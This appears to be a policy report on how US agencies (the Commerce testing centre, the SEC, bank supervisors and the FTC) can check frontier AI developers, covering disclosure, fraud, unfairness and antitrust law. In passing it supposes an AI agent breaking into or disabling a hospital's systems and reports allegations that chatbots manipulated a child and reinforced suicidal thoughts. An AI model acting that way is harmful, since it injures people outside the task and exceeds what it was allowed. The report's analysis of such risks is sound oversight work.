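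The centre reviews what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It focuses mainly on national security risks, such as a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It also examines foreign models, including Chinese ones, for hidden weaknesses. Developers can give the government access before release, so a review can come early enough to prevent harm if the company cooperates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have submitted top models. Officials have reportedly refused to publish the detailed framework, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell what result would count as a failure.

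If a company refuses to take part, the centre cannot demand the model, fine the company or delay the release. It can ask again, test whatever the company later sells to the public, and pass its concerns to officials with more power. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they avoid the voluntary route.

That threat may well work. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) notes that officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But the threat depends on the same uncertain reading of export law as the June order. If a court rejected that reading, much of the pressure behind the reviews would disappear. The arrangement also separates the people who understand a model from the people who can stop it. Kessler said his bureau does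 not necessarily consult other departments before sending an "is informed" letter.

The centre is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, compares its funding with what its assigned tasks would cost:

| Annual amount | What it represents |
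|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress for the 2026 financial year |
| About $15 million | The same, plus part of a loan from a government technology fund |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a centre that runs only basic tests and sets basic standards |
| $27 million | The White House's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the work the administration has assigned |

The $84 million also covers work other than model reviews, such as work on international standards, so testing alone would cost less. The estimate puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing power. These are upper limits implied by the budget, not actual staff counts.

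Agencies struggle to hire even when they have the money. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, far below what AI companies offer. The vehicle safety agency has similar trouble competing for software engineers.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Officials hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Supporters hope closer ties to the White House will bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that political officials will soften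 or suppress its findings. The centre has already stopped publishing its research, so the public would have trouble noticing if they did.

### Telling a shortage from a missing power

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but a company could still refuse a review unless Congress also made reviews compulsory. A larger budget, of $84 million, would let the centre test more models more thoroughly, but only models it could obtain.

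The following checklist separates the two kinds of problem for any agency:

| Question | Money can help if... | Congress must change the law if... |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agency receive the information? | Reports arrive, but nobody has time to read them | Companies may lawfully withhold reports, records or the model itself |
| Can its staff interpret it? | The agency needs more testers, training or computing power | Legal pay limits keep out the specialists it needs |
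| Can it act before the harm? | Models wait in a queue for testing | Its powers begin only with a sale, an export or an injury |
| Is its remedy proportionate? | It needs engineers and lawyers to design a narrow order | Its only available order is too weak, or stops far more than the danger |

The administration could fix some problems without a larger budget or a new law. For example, it could appoint a permanent director of the centre and resume publishing the centre's results.

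## Applying the checks to securities and financial regulators

The SEC is in a stronger position than the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has to ask companies for their models. Any company that sells shares to the American public must file audited accounts and describe the risks that could ruin its business, and executives who lie in these documents can go to prison. Some officials think this makes securities law a serious check on frontier AI developers.

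### What the SEC protects

Congress created the SEC after the crash of 1929 so that investors would have the facts to make their own decisions. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* identifies the main reports that listed companies file: the annual 10-K, the quarterly 10-Q, and the 8-K for important events in between. A company going public also files a registration statement on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for buyers.

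SEC staff check whether registration statements tell investors what the rules require. They do not decide whether the shares are a good buy or whether the business is good for anyone other than investors. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

Many disclosure duties, and nearly all fraud cases, depend on whether a fact is material. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, judges applying *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) consider both the probability of the event and how much it would likely affect the company. A small chance of bankruptcy can therefore be material, while a $50,000 fine that a large company is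 sure to receive usually is not. A danger to the public is material mainly because it might the expose the company to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

Buyers can sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or omits something the rules require, and the company is liable even if the mistake was honest. For other public statements, investors mostly rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, under which they must show intent or recklessness. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over an omission under that rule's ban on misleading statements unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

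The SEC has already used its fraud powers against false claims about AI. In March 2024 it found that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had advertised uses of AI that did not exist. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. In 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were doing it. These cases concerned overstated uses of AI, not models that were dangerous because of what they could do.

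SEC examiners also inspect brokers, investment advisers and other firms that register with the agency. The examination priorities for 2026 included checking whether these firms describe their AI accurately and supervise how they use it. The 2027 priorities apply to the same kinds of firm. Listing its shares does not make a developer one of these firms, so the examiners have no routine reason to visit its laboratory.

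### Can securities law enforce safety pledges?

Curi reports that Kupor and other officials believe third-party audits and direct reporting to boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight, and there is a strong case for this view.

Most of the companies that signed the White House accord are now publicly traded. Google's parent, Meta and Nvidia have been for years, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX went public in June and Anthropic in November. Once an auditor tells a board committee in writing that a safety control has failed, the directors can't later claim they didn't know. If the company keeps telling investors that the control works, a court could easily find recklessness.

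The sums can be far larger than ordinary regulatory fines. If a concealed safety failure cut the value of a $2 trillion company by 10%, its investors would lose $200 billion, and those who had bought while the company was misleading them could sue. Their lawyers are paid a share of the winnings, so these suits do not depend on an agency's budget. The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, which gives employees a reason to report what an agency might never discover. The duty to be truthful applies while a model is still in training, when most consumer and product safety laws do not yet apply.

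The SEC can punish a false assurance about safety, as its case against Boeing shows. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing issued a statement vouching for the aircraft's safety, although an internal review had already found a safety problem in its flight control software. A second MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. In September 2022 the SEC announced that Boeing would pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, for misleading investors. That was almost four years after the statement, and aviation regulators, not the SEC, had grounded the aircraft.

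The main weakness of the argument is that securities law punishes a difference between what a company says and what it does. A company can remove the difference by behaving more safely, but it can also promise less, which is usually cheaper. To prove that a broken promise was fraud, investors generally have to show that the company never meant to keep it or was hiding facts that made it misleading.

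Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates the problem. The old policy committed the company to pause development in some circumstances, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewriting, acknowledges that people had easily come to think the promise was binding, but points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic published eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Because the company made these changes publicly, an investor would have trouble arguing that they were deceptive.

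Securities law is better at enforcing the accuracy of statements about present facts. A listed company that falsely told investors it had hired an independent safety auditor would be in serious legal trouble. A company that hired one, received a terrible report and made no public claims about its controls might not have to publish anything, unless the findings were material and a specific reporting rule covered them.

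*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes strengthening this route by requiring companies to disclose the material effects of their AI. It also proposes reversing changes Congress made in 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting. That could matter for OpenAI, which was still private in July 2026. Investors would learn much more under these reforms, and journalists and other regulators could use the information too, but the company would still decide what to do with a dangerous model.

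### Anthropic's November 2026 prospectus

Anthropic's registration statement is the best available test because the company used it to disclose that it had met one of its own safety thresholds, which concerns how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

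The wording changed quickly over fifteen days:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner found no separate announcement of this important decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public apparently first learned of it from an investor document. The admission that Anthropic had previously missed an acceleration also helps anyone judge whether the company can supervise itself.

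Fear of liability may well explain the updates. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings. Other explanations are possible, though. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by then.

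The disclosure left out most of what a safety official would ask about. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen more, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

The SEC could have asked for some of these details. Its staff can send comments on a registration statement, and the agency can delay the sale or stop it if the document is misleading. It is too early to know whether staff asked about this paragraph. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a first amendment usually either answers SEC comments or updates the accounts, and that the 2 November amendment updated the accounts. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect before releasing its correspondence,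 so any exchange would become public in mid-December at the earliest.

If the determination later proves misleading, investors or the SEC can sue. Because it is partly an opinion about the future, they could not win just by showing that it was wrong. They would have to show that Anthropic did not believe it or misled investors by leaving out facts about its basis.

But the SEC could not use the threshold to do anything about the research. No securities statute makes AI-accelerated progress a trigger for inspections, safeguards or a pause, and SEC accountants are not trained to evaluate forecasts of model capabilities. Even an order stopping the share sale would not have stopped the work, because the company already had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's (2026) calculation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

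Investors did not visibly object either. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its estimate of $70 to $78. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, nine days after the disclosure. This doesn't show what investors thought of the threshold, since revenue and general enthusiasm also affect the price. But they had little reason to see it as bad news. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A shareholder might therefore see faster AI-driven research as a reason to buy, even though a safety regulator would treat it as a warning.

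### Why a truthful warning can leave the danger in place

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is at most 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion a year. The remaining expected damage, at least $5 billion a year, falls on the people harmed or on whoever helps them.

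A safeguard that costs $7 billion a year and removes the risk would be worth buying for society as a whole, because it prevents $10 billion of expected damage. But it saves shareholders at most $5 billion, so a board that looks only at their interests will refuse to pay for it.

A 1% chance of losing everything is very likely material to investors, so the company should mention it in the prospectus. Buyers may then pay slightly less for the shares. But a full and truthful warning meets the company's disclosure duty without reducing the risk.

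More generally, if *p* is the yearly probability of the accident, *V* the company's value and *L* the amount it would have to pay, shareholders' expected loss is *p* × min(*V*, *L*). The table keeps *V* at $500 billion and *p* at 1%.

| Damage | Share the company must pay | Expected damage a year | Shareholders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | All | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | All | $10 billion | $5 billion |
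| $1 trillion | One fifth | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 trillion | All | $100 billion | $5 billion |

When the damage is less than the company's value and the courts make it pay in full, shareholders have the right incentive, and good disclosure can help a lot. The problem is worst for huge accidents and for harms that victims cannot trace to the developer. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so its shareholders have more to lose than those of the invented company. At that value, they could cover the whole $1 trillion, but not $10 trillion.

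Insurance might close some of the gap, because an insurer that expected to pay would insist on safeguards. But *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) points to the company's own warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

Large investment funds complicate the example more seriously. A fund that owns a little of every listed company would lose money on its other holdings if an AI accident damaged the economy, so it might want the $7 billion safeguard. At Anthropic, such funds would have trouble insisting on it, because the founders' special class of share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and a trust has the general power to elect a majority of the board.

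Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This lets them buy the safeguard without breaching their duty to shareholders. But the SEC does not enforce this balancing duty, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a sufficiently large stake can sue over it. A hospital that loses its computers to a runaway agent therefore cannot sue to enforce it.

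### When the SEC supervised investment banks

The SEC has taken responsibility for preventing a danger to the whole economy once before. From 2004 to 2008 it supervised the five largest independent investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Three of them collapsed or had to find a buyer in 2008.

The SEC already regulated the banks' brokerage subsidiaries, chiefly to protect customers' money, but no agency had authority over the parent companies, which owned many other businesses. In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, which let a parent company volunteer for supervision of its whole group. In return, its brokerage could use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed, which usually let it hold less than the standard rule required. The banks also had reason to join because the European Union was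 threatening to restrict the operations of American firms that lacked a supervisor for the whole group.

A participating bank had to keep its capital above 10% of its risk-weighted assets. It also had to hold enough cash and saleable assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing, send the SEC regular reports, and let SEC staff inspect its books. On paper, this was a substantial regime that let officials act before a bank failed.

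The programme had about 25 staff in 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reported about 13 people monitoring the banks, in teams of three per bank, and seven inspectors. Yet the programme's stated goal included protecting the broader financial system, and none of the SEC's published criteria for judging its success directly concerned a bank's failure and the effect on that system.

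Bear Stearns had invested heavily in mortgage securities, using a lot of borrowed money. Two of its hedge funds collapsed in June 2007. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that the bank was short of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. The Federal Reserve provided emergency money on 14 March, and two days later JP Morgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns.

Bear Stearns met the programme's capital requirement throughout that week, according to its own figures. It had also increased its reserve of cash and saleable assets from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to as much as $21 billion in early March 2008. The rules accounted for the possibility that a bank might lose its unsecured loans, but wrongly assumed that it could always borrow against good collateral.

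The Inspector General found that staff had known about many of the warning signs. Bear Stearns' mortgage holdings had exceeded its own internal limits, its risk management team was understaffed and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and its total assets were about 33 times its capital. Staff did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. An expert who reviewed the files thought staff had acted as though they had no mandate to demand more capital while the capital ratio stayed above 10%.

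Some other findings bear directly on the AI accord. The programme's rules required external auditors to check the banks' risk controls, but SEC staff, without proper authority, let the banks' internal auditors do it instead. A promise of an independent audit is worth much less if officials can quietly accept a substitute. The SEC also approved four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them.

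The SEC division that routinely reviews company reports was also late in reviewing Bear Stearns' 2006 annual report, which deprived investors of information about the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. The Inspector General thought this information might also have helped to dispel the rumours. He did not try to establish what caused the collapse, so the audit doesn't show that better supervision would have saved the bank.

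Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme on 26 September 2008. By then Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" because banks could withdraw whenever they liked, which weakened the programme's perceived mandate (Cox, 2008, *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*). Three days earlier, he had told the Senate that no law authorised the programme or required the parent companies to comply with it, and had described the SEC as "first and foremost" a law enforcement agency (Cox, 2008, *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets*).

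Cox's explanation is convenient for the SEC because it shifts much of the blame to Congress. No bank withdrew before the crisis, and the European rule made leaving expensive. The staff could also have pressed Bear Stearns much harder. Cox himself testified that bank supervisors with full legal powers had used similar risk models and also failed to prevent collapses. Compulsory powers would probably have helped, but the SEC also needed people who would recognise the danger and believe that preventing it was their job.

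This history is a bad sign for putting the SEC in charge of frontier AI, as one proposal for a body modelled on FINRA would partly do. Investment banks were in the business the SEC knew best, and AI is less familiar to it.

### Bank supervisors and AI cyber risk

Other financial authorities became involved with frontier AI through their duty to keep banks running. The US Treasury, which leads the government's cyber defence work with financial firms, got involved as the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials and business leaders. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Bessent had helped develop an AI oversight plan partly meant to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. UK authorities issued a statement in May 2026 on the cyber risk that frontier models pose to banks.

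Bank supervision fits AI-enabled hacking much better than securities disclosure does. If hackers shut down a bank's payment system, the bank's supervisor is responsible for dealing with it, whether the hackers wrote the code themselves or had a model write it. Supervisors already employ people who examine computer security, and protecting a bank from hackers supports their primary mission. They can also act before an attack, as in Britain, where banks must show that they can keep important services running through severe but plausible disruptions. American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred.

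Supervisors can sometimes oversee a bank's suppliers as well. American bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten financial stability, and regulators can then set rules for the services it provides to financial firms. An AI developer might qualify if enough banks came to depend on its models. But these powers concern the supplier's services to the financial sector, and a hacker may well use a model that no bank has bought.

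| Harm | What bank supervisors can do | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers use a model to attack a bank | Make the bank strengthen its defences and plan its recovery | Whether the developer should restrict the model |
| Many banks depend on one model, and it fails | Make them prepare alternatives, and possibly examine the supplier | Businesses outside finance that use the same model |
| Criminals fake a customer's voice to steal money | Require better identity checks | The same trick used against the customer's family |
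| Hackers use a model to attack a hospital | Almost nothing | The hospital and its patients |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Plan for banks to stay open in an emergency | The weapon |

Schwab and colleagues found a similar limit abroad. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally requires companies to evaluate the models they build. New York's financial regulator will have a wider role, but only because the state passed a law specifically about frontier AI.

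Work on bank security can still help people outside banking. Banks and hospitals often run the same operating systems and network equipment, so when a large bank presses a manufacturer to fix a flaw, other users, including hospitals, benefit too, although bank supervisors will not check that hospitals have installed the fix.

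## Applying the checks to competition and consumer protection agencies

The FTC has a wider mandate than the SEC or the bank supervisors. It can act against most businesses, and it protects people whether or not they are investors. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The second ban is the legal basis for most of what the agency has done about AI.

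### Deception and unfairness

To prove deception, FTC lawyers must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. They don't have to show that the company meant to mislead. Investors suing over most public statements must prove intent or recklessness, so a false safety claim is easier to challenge under consumer law than under securities law.

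Unfairness does not require a false statement at all. Under a definition that Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

A companion chatbot, which imitates a friend, a partner or a fictional character, fits this test fairly well when the user is a child. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a 2024 lawsuit over a boy's suicide. The suit alleges that chatbots on Character.AI drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. A death is a substantial injury, although the FTC has said since 1980 that emotional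 distress alone usually isn't. A child may not recognise manipulation, and parents cannot supervise conversations they don't know about.

On the third condition, the company would point to the many users who enjoy the product. But the FTC could object to a narrower practice that has very few benefits, such as letting a 13-year-old continue a romantic role-play or failing to interrupt a conversation about suicide. Causation would probably be harder to prove, because a teenager may have been depressed before he turned to the chatbot.

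The test fits poorly when a hacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients suffer a serious injury that they could not have avoided, but they are not the developer's customers. That alone may not defeat the case. Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques on a bank account without properly checking that they controlled it. Fraudsters used it to create cheques on other people's accounts, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held Neovi responsible for an unfair practice, even though the account holders had never dealt with the site.

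A frontier model has far more legitimate uses than Neovi's website, which makes the third condition difficult to meet. Suppose a model brings its users $1 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% chance each year of helping someone do $20 billion of damage. The expected annual damage is 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million, so selling the model is not unfair. Now suppose a filter costing $50 million a year would halve the risk. Selling the model without the filter might be unfair, because it saves $50 million but adds $100 million of expected damage. But the FTC would need evidence for these figures, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack with much confidence.

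The FTC would have a better case if the developer's own agent broke into the hospital during a test, because the injury would not depend on an outside criminal's actions.

### Broken safety promises

When a company breaks a promise, the FTC can bring a deception case, which doesn't require weighing harms against benefits. If a chatbot company tells parents that teenagers can't reach its romantic characters when they can, the parents have relied on a false statement about the product. The same reasoning applies to broken privacy promises. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the chats of 2.1 million minors were due to be auctioned on 1 December in the company's bankruptcy. Oregon's attorney general had by then secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

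In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, for offering its customer list for sale after promising never to share it. A Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart later paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

A broken promise to block hacking requests is less useful to the FTC. The agency would have to show that the promise mattered to the developer's customers, some of whom may not care what the model does to strangers. Others might, such as a bank that chose the developer partly for its safeguards. If the FTC won, it could ban the false claim and perhaps require a safety programme with regular outside assessments. It often imposes similar requirements for 20 years after a data security failure. Such an order could do real good, but it would not compensate the hospital, and the developer could promise less next time, as under securities law.

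### The FTC's AI cases

Most of the FTC's AI cases have concerned exaggerated claims. In September 2024 it announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. FTC staff described three of them as familiar cases about deceptive business opportunities, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A fourth company, DoNotPay, paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The agency has continued to bring such cases under its current chairman, Ferguson. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, when testing showed it was 53% accurate on general text.

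Unlike the others, the fifth case in the 2024 group concerned what customers might do with a tool. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In December 2024 the FTC banned the company from offering a review generator. On 22 December 2025 it set that order aside, which Inside Privacy describes as the agency's first action to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that only two of the commission's five seats were then filled, both by Republicans.

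The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be responsible for deception by its customers: it wrote the deceptive marketing material, it sold something inherently deceptive, or it had reason to know that the customer would use the product to violate Section 5. The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr alleged none of these. The complaint also did not allege that anyone had published a fake review. The commissioners repeated an argument from Ferguson's 2024 dissent that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

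The commissioners had a good point about the thin evidence against Rytr. But their reasoning makes it harder to hold a developer responsible for what a hacker does with its model, because the model has legitimate uses and the developer usually doesn't know which users are criminals. Even a developer that ignored repeated warnings about one account might have a defence, because shutting down a hospital is a crime but doesn't necessarily violate Section 5, whereas using the model to run scams probably does.

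In September 2025, the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children before and after release, made money from users' attention, and enforced age limits. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose.

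A year later the FTC was closer to enforcement. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September 2026 that the agency had opened an investigation that summer. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and that the FTC planned to make executives testify. The request for marketing materials suggests that staff want to compare what the companies told customers with what happened.

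These demands bring the FTC closer to the companies' unreleased models than most regulators have come. But several of the incidents happened during testing, so the agency may struggle to build a consumer protection case from what it learns. It would still learn a good deal, and Ferguson, who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, could share the general lessons with that task force even if the FTC never sued.

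State attorneys general have moved faster on chatbots. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the Character.AI bankruptcy warning that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors.

Trump has asked the FTC to use Section 5 against some state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on AI that would, among other things, explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that forcing a developer to alter an accurate answer amounts to forcing it to deceive its customers. This is a scope claim designed to reduce regulation, and it looks weak. Section 5 does not mention overriding state law, and after *Loper Bright*,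 judges would interpret it for themselves. The theory also would not obviously affect a state law that makes developers publish safety plans or report incidents, because such a law doesn't require them to change any answers.

### Staff, budget and refunds

For the 2026 financial year, the FTC asked Congress for $383.6 million and about 1,100 staff, down from $425.7 million the year before and roughly 1,300 staff when Ferguson took over in January 2025. In the late 1970s it had more than 1,700. The same staff also review mergers, pursue monopolies and deal with scams across most of the economy. Many are lawyers or economists, so the agency would probably need outside experts to judge a frontier developer's safeguards.

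The Supreme Court has also limited the FTC's power to recover money. For decades the agency had used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which mentions only injunctions, to ask federal courts to make companies repay customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the justices unanimously held that this section does not let courts order such payments. The case involved a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC had returned $11.2 billion to consumers in the five years before the ruling.

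The FTC can still recover money when a company breaks a specific consumer protection rule. Otherwise, to get money back, it must usually finish a case before its own administrative judges and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. If the company later breaks an FTC order, the fine can be about $53,000 per violation, and a company with millions of users can quickly accumulate violations. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier order.

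A chatbot company that illegally collects data from children under 13 can face fines immediately, because Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998 and the FTC wrote a rule under it. No comparable rule covers a developer whose model helps a hacker.

### Children's advertising and the 1980 statute

In 1978, under chairman Michael Pertschuk, the FTC tried to use its unfairness power for a much broader purpose. It proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something. For somewhat older children, it proposed banning advertisements for the sugary foods most likely to damage teeth and requiring companies that advertised other sugary foods to pay for nutritional messages.

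The FTC had reason to think it had the authority. The Supreme Court had described its unfairness power very broadly in 1972, and Congress had confirmed in 1975 that it could write rules for whole industries. The agency could also plausibly argue that young children cannot protect themselves from persuasion they don't recognise. But broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies fought the proposal, and a *Washington Post* editorial said it would make the FTC a "national nanny". Congress let the FTC's funding lapse in 1980, and the agency briefly closed.

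The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 stopped the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for its children's advertising rule or any similar one. The Act also restricted the agency's work on insurance and several other subjects. It gave Congress a veto over FTC rules, but the Supreme Court struck down that veto in 1983. The FTC dropped the advertising proposal in 1981. Its staff still thought that young children were vulnerable to advertising but had found no practical way to keep advertisements from reaching them without also removing advertisements that older viewers could judge for themselves.

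The three-part unfairness test comes from the same dispute. The FTC adopted it in December 1980 to reassure Congress that the agency would focus on concrete injuries, and Congress made it law in 1994. The limits that an official may find too narrow for AI therefore arose from an earlier attempt to stretch the agency's mandate.

This history suggests that an agency can lose politically before any court decides whether it has the authority it claims, and that the damage can spread to its other work. But the FTC was also regulating used-car dealers, funeral homes and other businesses with allies in Congress, so the lesson is less clear. Children's advertising may have been the most convenient target for a wider revolt. Congress later passed narrower laws, including limits on advertising during children's programmes in 1990. Still, an unfairness case about one company's reckless handling of an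 AI agent would be much safer for the FTC than a rule governing when every developer may release a model.

### Agreements between rivals

The FTC's competition work can conflict directly with AI safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing their effects on competition. The risk for AI developers depends mainly on what they agree to do:

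| Cooperation | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about a new jailbreak | Low | Each company still chooses its own prices and release dates |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Moderate | The testers may learn a rival's plans |
| Writing a common safety standard | Moderate | Customers may benefit, but large companies could design it to exclude small ones |
| Agreeing to train or release models more slowly | High | Customers get less than competition would have given them |
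| Asking Congress to impose limits | Very low | Courts protect requests to the government |

An agreement that restrains competition can violate antitrust law even if the parties mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

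Competition lawyers also remember companies accused of cooperating to avoid improving their products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued over the proposed slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs place most of the alleged coordination on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation.

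Competition agencies will probably find it difficult to prove an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without committing their companies to anything, and courts require more evidence than similar behaviour by rivals. But public statements can form part of an agreement, so the executives took some legal risk by answering each other.

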